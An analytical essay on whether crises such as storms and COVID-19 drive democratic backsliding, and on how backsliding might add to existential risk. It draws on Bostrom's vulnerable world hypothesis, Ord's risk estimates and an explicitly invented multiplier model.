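Politicians can choose when to declare an emergency but not when a cyclone arrives, so *Storm Autocracies* (Rahman, Anbarci and Ulubaşoğlu, 2022) uses storms to test whether disasters themselves weaken democracy. It covers island countries from 1950 to 2020, excluding the very smallest and the largest, such as Australia and Indonesia. A storm can cross most of a small island, so it is more likely to affect national politics there than in a country where it hits one stretch of coast.

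The study compares changes in democracy after storms with changes over the same period in islands that had none. It controls for permanent differences between countries, events that affected every country in a given year, and each country's own long-term trend. It measures democracy with the Polity score, which runs from −10 to 10.

In the year after a storm, a country's Polity score was about 0.7 points (roughly 3.5% of the scale) lower than it would otherwise have been. Polity scores are whole numbers, so this average must combine many storms followed by no change with a few followed by larger falls. The effect lasted six or seven years. It disappeared when the researchers shifted each storm's date by ten years.

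Rahman and colleagues' main list of storms can include a storm because the government declared an emergency, so governments that declare emergencies readily may appear to have more storms. They therefore built a second measure from wind speed, air pressure and the length of each storm's path over land. With this measure they found a similar result, a fall of about 4.25% of the scale.

Rahman and colleagues explain the pattern as a bargain. People who get no help after a storm may revolt, so the government provides relief while restricting political rights, and citizens tolerate the restrictions because they need the relief. In 1930, a hurricane killed about 2,000 people in the Dominican Republic less than four weeks after Rafael Trujillo became president. He organised a prompt response under martial law, which lasted until 1934. By then he had silenced the opposition or driven it underground.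 But Trujillo had taken power through a coup and a rigged election, so the hurricane probably sped up his dictatorship rather than causing it.

Rahman and colleagues found no such effect in the average coastal or landlocked country. Many of the storm-prone islands were not democracies before the storms, so the measured effect partly reflects autocracies becoming harsher. Repeated disasters may have wider effects. IGCC, a research institute of the University of California, reports that they make backsliding 1.5 times more likely, mainly through emergency measures, and particularly where the state is too weak to deal with people's grievances.

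### Democratic violations during COVID-19

COVID-19 gave nearly every government a reason to restrict freedom at the same time. In spring 2020, V-Dem judged 48 countries to be at high risk of "pandemic backsliding". *Pandemic backsliding* (Edgell, Lachapelle and colleagues, 2021) then tracked what 144 governments did from March to December 2020.

They did not count a lockdown or a delayed election as a violation in itself, because either could be a reasonable response. They looked for seven kinds of abuse:

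- discrimination, as when Bulgaria singled out Roma communities
- breaches of rights that governments may never suspend
- violent enforcement, as in Kenya, where police enforcing curfews killed at least 21 people
- emergency measures with no end date
- excessive limits on the legislature
- official disinformation about the disease
- restrictions on the media

Only 14 of the 144 countries had no violations. Media restrictions were the most common violation, with major ones in 90 countries. Fifty-one countries imposed emergency measures without a time limit. Autocracies committed more violations on average, but some democracies did worse than some autocracies.

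Edgell and colleagues found no link between a country's overall level of violations and its reported COVID-19 deaths, after adjusting for its earlier death rate, the age and health of its population, and its health spending. The same was true of excess mortality, though only 63 countries had the data and none was in sub-Saharan Africa. Deaths in one quarter did not predict more violations in the next, so there was little sign that governments became more abusive because they were harder hit. Governments that jailed journalists or sidelined parliament therefore saw no visible health benefit from doing so. These results don't show whether lockdowns saved lives, because ordinary lockdowns did not count as violations.

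Countries with violent enforcement had more deaths, perhaps because the violence made people less willing to comply, or because police became violent where people were already ignoring the rules. Countries that restricted the media reported fewer deaths. Edgell and colleagues suspect this was due to underreporting, but these countries also had lower excess mortality, which is much harder to hide, so underreporting may not be the whole explanation.

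*Pandemic Backsliding* (Kolvani, Lundstedt and colleagues, 2021) reports that the number of countries with major violations of democratic standards during the pandemic fell from 37 in the second quarter of 2020 to 19 a year later, while the number with none doubled to 34. Courts helped in some places. Lesotho's High Court ruled that the prime minister's closure of parliament was illegal, and Malawi's courts stopped a lockdown that the president had tried to impose without legislators' approval. However, courts in some countries also struck down useful quarantine and testing rules, according to *COVID‐19 and democratic resilience*.

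El Salvador's courts ruled three times against President Nayib Bukele over arbitrary detentions, but he defied them, and in May 2021 his allies in the legislature removed the judges responsible. The following March, after a wave of gang killings, the legislature declared a new state of emergency, which it was still renewing every month more than three years later. Murders fell steeply, and Bukele won re-election by a huge margin in 2024 despite a constitutional ban on consecutive terms.

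V-Dem's reports at the time concluded that the pandemic had not caused more autocratization in 2020 and had only a limited effect on the global trend in 2021. Those conclusions may have been slightly too reassuring, since V-Dem's revised count of autocratizing countries peaked in 2021, though the causes of that peak are hard to separate. Myanmar had a military coup that year, and in Tunisia, President Kais Saied suspended parliament after protests partly about the government's handling of COVID-19. The pandemic seems to have helped leaders who were already weakening checks, but there is little evidence that it turned healthy democracies into failing ones.

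### Crises that bring rulers down

Luke Kemp, a Cambridge researcher who studies societal collapse, has used the term "stomp reflex" for governments' habit of answering threats with repression. Officials who expect a disaster to cause panic and disorder may use force when people mostly need help. In 2005, days after Hurricane Katrina and amid exaggerated reports of violence in New Orleans, police shot at unarmed people on the Danziger Bridge and killed two of them.

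*Democratising Risk* (Cremer and Kemp, 2024) applies a similar concern to research on existential risk. It warns of "response risk", the danger that measures against a catastrophe do more harm than good. For example, a government could introduce surveillance to prevent an attack, then use it against its critics.

Governments can also respond to a crisis without repression. About half of the world's governments declared no state of emergency in the first half of 2020, although they faced the same virus. A crisis can also turn people against an authoritarian government. The Asian financial crisis of 1997–98 severely damaged Indonesia's economy and led to riots and mass protests. President Suharto resigned after 32 years in power, and the country held free elections the next year. After the 1985 Mexico City earthquake, survivors formed a protest movement against the government that had failed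 them.

In a 2011 statistical study, the economists Markus Brückner and Antonio Ciccone found that democracy scores in sub-Saharan Africa tended to rise after droughts had reduced incomes. When people are poorer they have less to lose by protesting, so a ruler may have to offer concessions. A crisis threatens whoever is in power, so it can make an autocracy more democratic as well as weaken a democracy. The outcome depends largely on whether the ruler controls the relief money and the police, and on whether people blame the government for the damage.

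### A simple model of the loop

Suppose that one unit of crisis adds *a* units of backsliding, and one unit of backsliding adds *b* units of crisis. A shock of one unit of crisis then adds *a* units of backsliding, which add *ab* units of new crisis, which cause further backsliding, and so on. The total amount of crisis is

1 + ab + (ab)² + (ab)³ + … = 1/(1 − ab),

as long as *ab* is below 1.

With invented values of a = 0.2 and b = 0.3, *ab* is 0.06 and the total is 1/0.94, or about 1.06. The loop makes the original shock about 6% worse, and nearly all of that increase comes from the first round.

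Stronger feedback would amplify the shock much more. If *a* and *b* were both 0.7, the shock would roughly double, and if both were 0.9, it would grow about fivefold. If *ab* reached 1, each round would be at least as large as the one before, and the spiral would continue until something outside the model stopped it, such as an election, a foreign intervention or having no checks left to remove.

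The loop also needs a crisis that bad government can cause or worsen. Backsliding may increase the deaths from a hurricane but cannot cause one, and it has more influence over wars, epidemics and economic collapses. Recovery also weakens the loop, because a country that restores its courts before the next crisis faces it from a stronger position. The modest effects in the studies of storms, COVID-19 and emissions suggest that *ab* is usually well below 1. None of those studies covers an event like a nuclear war or an engineered pandemic, so they don't measure how strong the feedback would be after one.

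### Why the harm from backsliding can look too large

Even weak feedback between crises and backsliding can badly distort estimates of the harm that backsliding does. In the model, one unit of backsliding causes b = 0.3 units of crisis, and one unit of crisis causes a = 0.2 units of backsliding. This feedback amplifies a shock by only about 6%. But a researcher who simply compares countries will also pick up cases in which crisis led to backsliding. If outside shocks to crisis and to backsliding are unrelated and vary equally, the comparison will give an estimated effect of (a + b)/(1 + a²), or about 0.48, which is 60% too high.

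A shared cause can link democratic backsliding to health emergencies even when neither affects the other. Suppose a researcher has 1,000 cases, each covering one country for five years, and 200 of them include an economic crash. Backsliding occurs in half of the cases with a crash and a tenth of the others. A crash also raises the chance of a health emergency from 10% to 40%, because the government cuts hospital budgets. Backsliding doesn't change the chance of an emergency.

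| | Cases | Health emergencies | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backsliding, with a crash | 100 | 40 | 40% |
| Backsliding, no crash | 80 | 8 | 10% |
| No backsliding, with a crash | 100 | 40 | 40% |
| No backsliding, no crash | 720 | 72 | 10% |

Overall, 27% of the backsliding countries have a health emergency, compared with 14% of the others. Backsliding seems to double the risk, but the difference vanishes once the researcher looks only at countries that had an economic crash. A crash may therefore contribute to both backsliding and health emergencies. This is a realistic worry, since the 2008 financial crisis both strained Hungary's public budgets and helped Orbán win his two-thirds majority.

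Researchers can adjust only for causes they have measured, such as an economic crash, and Wigley and colleagues' study of health care has the same limitation. Storms strike almost at random, which helps researchers isolate the effects of disasters, but nothing comparable exists for backsliding. The best substitute may be very close elections, in which luck partly decides whether a leader hostile to the courts takes office.

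If crises tend to bring down leaders who were weakening democracy, *a* is negative, and a simple comparison will instead make backsliding look less harmful than it is.

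## Whether concentrated power could lower catastrophic risk

China's early record against COVID-19 and the case for environmental authoritarianism suggest that rulers with few checks might handle some familiar dangers better. The most serious argument for concentrated power, however, concerns technologies that nobody has invented yet.

### The vulnerable world hypothesis

Nuclear weapons need plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to produce. In 2019 the philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, asked what would have happened if anyone could have set off a nuclear explosion with a battery, some metal and two sheets of glass. He thought that a few people would have used the discovery to destroy cities, whatever the law said. His argument runs roughly as follows:

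1. People keep inventing technologies and cannot un-invent them.
2. Some future technology may let individuals or small groups cause mass destruction with materials that are easy to get.
3. Among billions of people, a few would use it even if they expected to be caught or killed, so the threat of punishment would not stop them all.
4. Secrecy, restricted materials and efforts to change people's values may not work either. Scientists elsewhere can rediscover a secret, and nobody can confiscate all the world's glass.
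5. Governments would therefore need to watch people closely enough to stop nearly every attempt before it succeeded.
6. A single country that refused to do this could endanger all the others, so some global authority would have to make every country take part.

Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that technological development will eventually make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless policing and global governance become far stronger. He defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's people or a fall of more than half in world output lasting over a decade.

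He also considers technologies that would tempt governments themselves, such as one that let a country destroy a rival's nuclear forces without fear of retaliation. Reducing that danger would require global governance. Domestic surveillance would do little about it and might make it worse, since strong states have fought the bloodiest wars.

To show what very effective policing might involve, Bostrom imagines everyone wearing a "freedom tag" with cameras and microphones. AI would analyse the recordings and alert officers to suspicious behaviour. He calculates that the system would cost about $140 per person per year, less than 1% of world output.

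Bostrom does not recommend building this system. He treats the hypothesis as an open question, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. He sees it as a reason to strengthen surveillance and global governance, but declines to judge whether that reason outweighs the dangers, which include helping despots prevent rebellion. His practical suggestions are more modest: background checks in some laboratories, better tracking of dangerous materials, and having a small number of closely monitored companies make DNA to order.

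He argues against waiting for a clear threat before building a surveillance system, because the system would take years to build and a dangerous discovery might spread in days. One option is to build it early and leave most of it switched off, which he admits would be "turnkey totalitarianism". To reduce that risk, he suggests designs that work only when several independent bodies give permission.

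Bostrom's argument is mainly about a state's capacity to stop individuals, not a leader's freedom from courts and elections. It covers acts that nearly everyone opposes, such as destroying a city, and an elected parliament could vote for measures against those. But a constitution might protect privacy too strongly to allow the necessary surveillance, and Bostrom's argument implies that such protection would endanger the rest of the world.

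Backsliding is also unlikely to lead to the global authority he describes. The Australian politician Andrew Leigh believes that populists tend to distrust experts, public institutions and international organisations, according to an Independent Institute review of his book. Leaders with that outlook have little reason to accept a global inspector.

The economist Robin Hanson (2018), in *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, was sceptical that technology is making the world more vulnerable to small groups. A comment on the online essay *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World* points out that very good vaccines or protective equipment could defeat an engineered disease without mass surveillance.

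### Voters and the distant future

A more familiar argument for weaker checks is that elected leaders neglect dangers beyond the next election. In 2009 the political scientists Andrew Healy and Neil Malhotra found that American voters rewarded the president's party for spending on disaster relief but not on preparation. They estimated that each dollar spent on preparation prevented about $15 of future damage.

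Gregory and Maheshwari explain why this is hard to fix within a democracy. People pay for pandemic defences now but may never see the pandemic those defences prevent, and the future people who would benefit cannot vote. Institutions strong enough to protect such spending from voters would need permanent powers, guaranteed budgets and officials who were hard to remove. They argue that a country that went far in this direction would no longer be a democracy.

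But preventing catastrophes also benefits people alive today. Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, argue that the cost-benefit analysis governments already use can justify much more prevention, without giving special weight to the distant future. Suppose a programme lowers by 1 in 10,000 the chance of a disaster that would kill all 340 million Americans. That saves 34,000 lives on average. If the government values each life at $10 million, roughly what American agencies use, it can justify spending up to $340 billion on the programme.

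Rulers who do not face elections do not reliably plan ahead either. The economist Mancur Olson argued in 1993 that an autocrat has reason to invest in the country if he expects to rule for decades, but to take what he can now if he fears a coup. Even secure rulers may sacrifice the future. From the 1960s, Soviet planners diverted the rivers feeding the Aral Sea to irrigate cotton, and most of the sea dried up. Norway's elected parliament, by contrast, set up a fund in 1990 to save oil income for later generations, and successive governments have kept it, although any parliament could abolish it.

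### Dangerous knowledge

Open societies can spread knowledge that helps people build weapons. In 2011 scientists in the Netherlands and the United States created versions of H5N1 bird flu that could spread through the air between ferrets. An American advisory board asked journals to leave out key details, then changed its mind, and both teams published in 2012. Bostrom suggests that the public argument drew more attention to the results than quiet publication would have.

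Openness is riskier when many people can each decide to publish dangerous findings. Suppose ten laboratories make the same dangerous discovery, and each has a 5% chance of wrongly deciding that publication is safe. The chance that at least one publishes is about 40% if they decide independently, but 5% if a single ruler with the same judgement decides for all of them.

A vote among the laboratories would lower the risk further. If six of the ten had to agree before any of them could publish, the chance of a mistake would be about 3 in a million. Real scientists share information and prejudices, so the benefit would be smaller. But the calculation shows that the danger comes from letting each laboratory act alone, and that binding joint decisions can reduce it without giving one person control.

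Democracies already restrict some knowledge. A 1946 US law makes information about nuclear weapons design secret from the moment someone thinks of it. After the 2001 anthrax letters, which killed five people, the United States tightened the vetting of staff who handle dangerous germs. The FBI concluded that the sender was a scientist at the US Army's biodefence laboratory, so keeping such work inside the state does not remove the danger.

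Secrecy can also help dangerous technology spread. The engineer A. Q. Khan copied uranium centrifuge designs while working in the Netherlands in the 1970s, which was a security failure in an open society. But he then used them in Pakistan's secret weapons programme, and his network later sold the technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. Openness also speeds up defences. Moderna finalised the design of its COVID-19 vaccine two days after Chinese scientists published the virus's genome.

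### Fewer AI developers

Competition between AI companies or countries may lead them to neglect safety. Bostrom describes a leading developer that must either release an AI before it is safe or give up its lead to someone more reckless. A 2016 paper by Bostrom, Stuart Armstrong and Carl Shulman models several teams that race to build the first very powerful AI and can go faster by taking fewer precautions. In this model, the danger can increase when there are more teams, when they are more hostile to each other and, more surprisingly, when they know more about each other's progress.

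This is a reasonable argument for fewer developers, but a merger ends the race only if it includes the main rivals. A government that merged its country's companies to beat another country might make the international race worse. With a single developer, fewer outsiders could recognise its mistakes, and its owners could seize power more easily. Governments could instead license a few developers and enforce the same safety rules on all of them, with courts able to review the decisions. The model's result about hostility also suggests that an agreement between rivals could reduce the danger without reducing their number.

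### When the cure is the larger danger

Caplan thinks fear of catastrophe could lead to totalitarianism. Writing for Econlib (2008), he warned that people who turn to world government to handle global catastrophic risks could be "paving the way for the greater threat". A frightened public might accept a world authority with powers over research, travel and private communication. Its founders might use these powers carefully, but they could not choose everyone who would hold them later.

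Caplan worries most about world government because free countries help to limit totalitarian ones, as he explained in an earlier post for Econlib (2005). People living under a totalitarian regime can see that others live better elsewhere, and some can escape. His estimate of the chance of lasting totalitarianism therefore rises steeply if only one country remains. The Cato Institute's *Cosmopolitan Case against World Government* similarly argues that nobody could move away from a bad world government.

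Bostrom's partial answer is that if governments are likely to build mass surveillance in a panic after an attack, a carefully designed system begun in calmer times might prevent something worse. That depends on the system continuing to be run carefully, and Cremer and Kemp doubt that it would be. They also point out that the organisations most able to create catastrophic technologies, such as armed forces, powerful states and huge technology companies, are often the ones that would control the surveillance.

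The record of secretive governments supports that objection. The Soviet Union had extensive surveillance and hid an illegal biological weapons programme. In 1957 a tank of nuclear waste exploded at its Mayak plutonium plant and contaminated a large area. The government evacuated thousands of people but did not publicly admit the accident until 1989. The CIA learned of the explosion within a few years and did not disclose it either, so secrecy in a democracy can have similar effects, at least for a time.

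Caplan's warning applies much more strongly to a world government than to background checks in laboratories. A rule that companies must screen orders for dangerous DNA would do very little to help an aspiring dictator.

### Strong inspection with limits

Intrusive inspection does not require an unchecked ruler. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), for example, checks nuclear material in more than 180 countries. Its inspectors measure uranium and plutonium, seal containers, install cameras and take swabs that can reveal traces of secret nuclear work. In the many countries that have accepted an additional agreement, they can also visit some places at very short notice.

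In 2004, months after South Korea brought its Additional Protocol with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) into force, its government disclosed that scientists had secretly enriched a small amount of uranium in 2000. Inspectors investigated, and South Korea remained a democracy throughout. The IAEA's powers come from treaties that governments choose to join. Its inspectors report to a board of 35 countries and cannot arrest anyone.

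The same features limit what the IAEA can do. North Korea expelled its inspectors in 2002 and later tested a bomb. Plutonium and enriched uranium are also scarce, which lets inspectors concentrate on relatively few sites. Biology laboratories are far more numerous, and much of their equipment has harmless uses. If ordinary people could make a weapon at home, safeguards of this kind would not be enough.

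Monitoring ordinary people is harder to keep within limits. After the 2001 terrorist attacks, the US National Security Agency collected records of most Americans' phone calls, and from 2006 a secret court approved the programme. The public learned of it only when the contractor Edward Snowden leaked documents in 2013. The next year the government's privacy oversight board reported that it had found no case in which the programme had made a concrete difference to a counterterrorism investigation. In 2015 an appeals court ruled the programme illegal and Congress ended it.

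Courts and elected politicians eventually reined in the programme, but only because a leak exposed it. Backsliding can also weaken such limits. In January 2025 Trump dismissed the three Democratic members of the privacy board, leaving it with too few members to do much of its work.

### Who should judge extreme risks

Cremer and Kemp want democratic judgement to begin earlier, when researchers study extreme risks. Researchers decide which futures count as catastrophes and which risks are worth taking to avoid them. For example, some would regard a permanent halt to technological progress as an existential catastrophe, but many other people might be content with it. Cremer and Kemp argue that a small, unrepresentative group should not settle such questions for everyone.

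Cremer and Kemp also expect a wider group to make better decisions, citing work by Lu Hong and Scott Page, whose model shows that a varied group of problem-solvers can outperform a more uniform group of individually better ones. The mathematician Abigail Thompson has disputed what that model proves. Cremer and Kemp's other reason is that ordinary citizens could block extreme measures, since they would have to live with the consequences. They propose that citizens' assemblies, in which members of the public hear evidence and discuss it, should examine policies before governments adopt them.

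One reader of *Technocracy vs populism*, an online essay, replied that the public often has no stable opinion to consult. Changing the wording of a poll can reverse its result, and few people follow the details of research funding or laboratory rules. Another reader, who had worked in policy research, thought that experts who lobby governments mostly take influence from other experts rather than from the public.

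These replies are stronger objections to polls than to assemblies, whose members have time to learn about a question. An assembly could reasonably decide how much privacy to give up for protection from engineered diseases. It would be less suitable for judging a secret laboratory result, because explaining the danger to its members could spread the dangerous knowledge.

### The facts that would decide the matter

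Whether concentrated power would lower the risk depends largely on how many people could cause a catastrophe. Bostrom thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million would commit mass destruction whatever the punishment. If everyone on Earth had the means, that would be over 8,000 people, and a police system that stopped 99.9% of them would still miss about eight. If only 10,000 specialists had the means, and they were no more dangerous than anyone else, there would be about a 1% chance that any of them was such a person. Careful screening of those specialists would then provide most of the protection, and nobody would need to watch the whole population.

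The amount of warning governments would get also matters, as does whether vaccines, filters or other defences could arrive in time. A parliament with several years' notice could debate new powers and set limits on them, but if it had only a few days, the powers would have to exist already.

It remains unclear whether courts, legislatures and independent inspectors can keep surveillance powers within limits for decades, including under a leader who wants to use them against opponents. If they can, a country could protect itself much better against small groups and still be able to replace its government. Otherwise, the case for these powers depends on whether the technology is more likely to cause a catastrophe than the people who control the surveillance.

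## How much backsliding could add to total risk

Weaker checks on government probably raise some risks and might lower others, so the overall effect depends on the size of each change. Toby Ord's *The Precipice* offers a way to compare these changes by how much each one affects the chance of an existential catastrophe over the next century.

### Ord's three measures

Let X be an existential catastrophe, Pr(X) its probability and f the level of a risk factor. Ord describes three ways to measure how much the factor matters.

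| Measure | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| Pr(X) at today's f, minus Pr(X) at the lowest achievable f | How much safer would the world be if people reduced the factor as far as they could? |
| Pr(X) at the highest f, minus Pr(X) at today's f | How much more dangerous could the world become if the factor got worse? |
| The slope of Pr(X) at today's f, or dPr(X)/df | How much difference does a small change make now? |

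Suppose total risk is 16% at today's level of backsliding, 15% at the lowest level anyone could achieve, and 21% if most of the world's democracies collapsed. Backsliding then contributes 1 percentage point today and could add another 5. A donor deciding whether to help defend one country's courts needs to know how much a small change in backsliding would affect total risk, because the money will change the level of backsliding only slightly. A small change could have almost no effect today even if a general collapse would be very dangerous, for example if most of the harm comes when a country loses its last working check on power.

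Ord's own example is great-power war. In *#72* (Wiblin, Koehler and Harris, 2020), a podcast interview, he guessed that removing any chance of such a war would cut existential risk over the next century by about a tenth. He put the total risk at 1 in 6, so war contributes about 1 in 60, or 1.7 percentage points. This estimate is for the table's top row, with zero chance of war as the lowest level. He guessed that climate change, through the strain it puts on governments, contributes between 0.1 and 1 percentage point.

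### Clare's model of great-power war

Critics can only agree or disagree with a single guess of "a tenth". In 2022 Stephen Clare, who also estimated the risk of permanent totalitarianism, divided great-power war into pathways and gave each step a probability. He put the chance of a serious, direct conflict between great powers before 2100 at about 35%. 80,000 Hours' later profile, *Great power conflict*, gives about the same chance for only the next 30 years or so.

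In the pathway that mattered most, countries invent weapons far more destructive than today's (which Clare thought more likely than not), use them in a war (30% to 70%), and thereby cause an existential catastrophe (0.5% to 25%). If these probabilities were 75%, 50% and 5%, for example, the chance of catastrophe if there is a war would be about 1.9%. Clare also estimated these steps for a century without a great-power war, because countries might still use such weapons, for instance by accident. The effect of war is the difference between the two results.

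Clare also considered a nuclear winter, a victor that imposes its values on the world forever, and a second disaster that strikes while the survivors are still weak. He put the last two at about 1 in 10,000 each, even if a war happened. Adding the pathways together, he estimated a 1% to 2% chance that great-power war leads to an existential disaster by 2100. More than 99% of that risk came from future weapons. His estimate is close to Ord's, but he knew Ord's figure, so their agreement is weak confirmation.

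Clare left international tension that never leads to war out of the model because he was too uncertain about this pathway. Such tension makes it harder for countries to cooperate against other dangers and gives them reasons to develop new weapons. But it may also speed up work on defences, and countries that refuse to copy each other's policies are less likely to all make the same mistake. Backsliding resembles this pathway more than the pathways he included, since it too affects risk mostly by changing how governments handle other dangers.

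Clare expected further research to change some of his probabilities by a factor of ten. Several academics he consulted disliked the model, partly because it leaves out feedback between steps. Someone who appears to be Clare later replied to *Can a war cause human extinction* and accepted that his earlier estimates for extinction-level wars, one of the model's inputs, were very likely too high.

### A demonstration for backsliding

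Nobody appears to have published a comparable model for democratic backsliding. Clare's estimate for totalitarianism treats lasting autocracy as a catastrophe in itself rather than as a factor that raises the risk of other catastrophes. The calculation below shows how a simple model would work. Its multipliers are invented, so the result is not an estimate of the real risk.

The table starts from Ord's 2020 risk estimates for the next century. Each multiplier shows how much a severe further decline in democracy might raise the risk in its row. The 10% increase for AI and pandemics has a loose precedent in Ord's suggestion in the interview that the strain of climate change might raise the largest risks by about a tenth. The last column shows how much total risk would rise if only that row changed.

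| Hazard | Ord's figure | Invented multiplier | Risk after decline | Added to the total (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 10% | 1.1 | 11% | 0.96 |
| Engineered pandemics | 3.33% | 1.1 | 3.67% | 0.30 |
| Nuclear war | 0.1% | 1.3 | 0.13% | 0.03 |
| Climate change | 0.1% | 1.05 | 0.105% | 0.004 |

If the hazards are independent, humanity's chance of avoiding all four is the product of its chances of avoiding each one. Without the decline, total risk is

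1 − (0.9 × 0.9667 × 0.999 × 0.999) = 13.2%.

With the decline, it is

1 − (0.89 × 0.9633 × 0.9987 × 0.99895) = 14.5%.

If the decline takes place, total risk rises by 1.3 percentage points. If the chance of such a decline were 30%, the expected increase would be about 0.4 points. The total is lower than Ord's estimate of 1 in 6 because it leaves out his other categories, such as unforeseen technologies and permanent dystopias.

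### How the AI multiplier decides the result

AI accounts for about three-quarters of the increase because its baseline risk is larger than the others, even though its multiplier is no larger than the one for pandemics and much smaller than the one for nuclear war. The next table varies the AI multiplier and holds the other three constant.

| AI multiplier | Total risk | Change from 13.2% (percentage points) |
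|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 11.6% | −1.6 |
| 0.9 | 12.5% | −0.6 |
| 1.0 | 13.5% | +0.3 |
| 1.1 | 14.5% | +1.3 |
| 1.5 | 18.3% | +5.1 |
| 2.0 | 23.1% | +9.9 |

If backsliding reduced AI risk by even 3 or 4% (a multiplier of about 0.97), that would cancel all the added risk from the other three hazards. Backsliding could reduce AI risk if an unchecked government slowed down a race between companies or left fewer of them in it. But it could raise AI risk substantially if such a government overruled its safety testers and frightened companies into dropping their limits. The Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic suggests a multiplier above 1, but a handful of cases is too few to show how far above.

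The result also depends on Ord's starting figures, each of which he thought could easily be three times too high or too low. If the true AI risk is 1 in 30, the original multipliers add about 0.7 points, and if it is 3 in 10, they add about 3.1. He reached his AI figure of 1 in 10 by combining a 50% chance that people create something more intelligent than humanity this century with a 20% chance that they then lose control of the future. After the progress of the past few years, 50% looks low. If it were 90%, AI risk would be 18%, and the decline would add about 2 points.

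Ord no longer holds all of his 2020 estimates. In *The Precipice Revisited*, he wrote that nuclear risk had risen since Russia's invasion of Ukraine, and that existential risk from climate change had fallen because extreme warming looked less likely. For pandemics, he weighed much faster vaccine development against the danger that AI would help people make weapons.

It is also unclear how much backsliding Ord's figures already include. He assumed that humanity would respond to growing dangers with substantial efforts to reduce them. Backsliding could prevent part of that response, which would be a reason to use larger multipliers. But anyone forecasting in 2020 probably expected some democratic decline, so multiplying their forecast by the full effect of backsliding would count the expected decline twice. *A critique of The Precipice*, written by four participants in a training programme,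 objects more generally that there is no evidence that forecasts are useful more than about five years ahead.

### Errors that change the answer

Adding Ord's 1.7 points for great-power war to the 1.3 points for backsliding would count some of the risk twice. Suppose backsliding raises the chance of a great-power war by a tenth, from 33% to about 37%. If the harm from war rises in proportion, backsliding adds about 0.17 points through war, which both totals include. Removing both factors would then lower risk by about 2.8 points, not 3.0. If most of the effect of backsliding came through war, the overlap would be much larger. Ord pointed out in the interview that, because of such overlap, the contributions from different risk factors need not add up to 100%.

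Adding a separate figure for permanent totalitarianism could also count some risk twice. Ord's AI figure mainly covers systems that escape human control, but readers disagree about whether it also includes people who use AI to seize power. If it does, it already covers the risk of AI-enabled dictatorship.

Researchers can also greatly overestimate the multiplier by using the full gap between democracies and autocracies. Suppose a hazard is twice as dangerous in a complete autocracy as in a complete democracy, and half of that gap is due to poverty. A country whose democracy score falls by 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1 has moved a tenth of the distance between the two. If harm rises in proportion, its multiplier is 1.05, not 2. Estimates from studies that follow countries over time can be even smaller. Bernauer and Böhmelt found such a small effect on emissions that even the climate multiplier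 of 1.05 may be too high.

Another error is to mix existential catastrophes with lesser ones. *Total existential risk* explains that comparing existential risks by probability alone assumes all such catastrophes are about equally bad. That assumption fails for disasters from which humanity would recover. Pr(X) excludes recoverable disasters, which is why nuclear war adds only 0.03 points in the demonstration.

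Nuclear war carries far more weight when the calculation counts expected deaths instead of existential risk. If a nuclear war that killed 2 billion people had a 5% chance of happening this century, and backsliding raised that chance by the same 30%, the increase would be 1.5 percentage points, or 30 million expected deaths. Someone who cares mainly about people alive this century would therefore worry much more about backsliding in nuclear-armed states than the table of existential risks suggests.

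### Which country declines

Backsliding happens in particular countries, and most of them have little influence over the largest risks. The demonstration instead treats backsliding as if it happened to the whole world at once.

A better model would weight each country by the share of each hazard that depends on how its government behaves. If backsliding raises a country's share of every risk by 10%, and half of a hazard depends on that country, the worldwide risk from that hazard is multiplied by 1.05. The weights below are invented, like the multipliers.

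| | Small state | State with nuclear weapons and leading AI companies |
|---|---|---|
| Weight for AI | 0% | 60% |
| Weight for engineered pandemics | 0.5% | 20% |
| Weight for nuclear war | 0% | 40% |
| Weight for climate change | 0.1% | 10% |
| Added to total risk (percentage points) | 0.0015 | 0.64 |

The same proportional decline adds more than 400 times as much risk in the second country. Most of that risk comes from AI. If the second country had no AI companies, its decline would add only about 0.06 points. V-Dem's count of 44 autocratizing countries gives each country equal weight, so it is a very poor measure of existential risk.

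Small countries can matter more than such weights suggest. Hungary could block EU decisions that required every member's consent, and leaders elsewhere copied Orbán's methods. A dangerous laboratory might also leak in a small country. But even if these effects made Hungary's weights 20 times as large, its democratic decline would add only 0.03 points.

By this reasoning, the United States deserves more attention than any other backsliding democracy. *Destabilization of the United States*, an essay first written in 2022, argues that people trying to reduce catastrophic risk have neglected it. The essay cites research that places the country in a category with a 4% annual risk of civil conflict. It also cites a forecast by Mike Berkowitz, who runs a network of donors to pro-democracy groups, that American democracy had a 50% chance of failing within six years.

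Neither number can be used directly in a model of existential risk. A constant 4% a year would mean about a one-in-three chance over a decade, but the average for a group of countries may not apply to an unusually rich country with old institutions. Berkowitz's six-year period ends in 2028, and V-Dem still classed the United States as an electoral democracy at the end of 2025. A civil conflict or a failed election would also be only an early step towards an existential catastrophe.

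### Comparing work on democracy with work on one hazard

People who choose between causes often consider how important a problem is, how tractable it is (how much progress extra effort would bring) and how neglected it is. The model covers only importance.

*The Precipice* suggests that people who have no idea which risks are more tractable should divide resources in proportion to each risk's contribution to the total. Under this rule, backsliding in the demonstration would get about an eighth as much as AI, two-fifths as much as engineered pandemics and 13 times as much as nuclear war. But *A critique of The Precipice* objects that Ord hardly tried to estimate tractability and gave no proof of the rule. It adds that some risks clearly differ in tractability, since defences against engineered diseases depend largely on known engineering and policy, while nobody fully understands how to make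 very advanced AI safe.

The 1.3 points can also be used to calculate how effective spending on democracy would have to be to match spending on other risks. Suppose a donor could remove 1% of the risk from engineered pandemics with $100 million. That would lower total risk by about 0.03 points. To achieve the same reduction through work on democracy, the $100 million would have to remove about 2.6% of the effect of backsliding. To match a project that removed 1% of AI risk, it would have to remove nearly 8%.

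Those targets are demanding because democracy is hard to influence from outside. Millions of voters decide elections, and any gain gives opponents a reason to spend more. The essay on American destabilisation estimates that for every dollar people spend on reducing polarisation, others probably spend at least a hundred making it worse. Foreign help can also backfire, as Orbán's measures against foreign-funded groups showed. A campaign to protect courts can easily become a campaign for one party, which makes the other party less willing to accept the courts.

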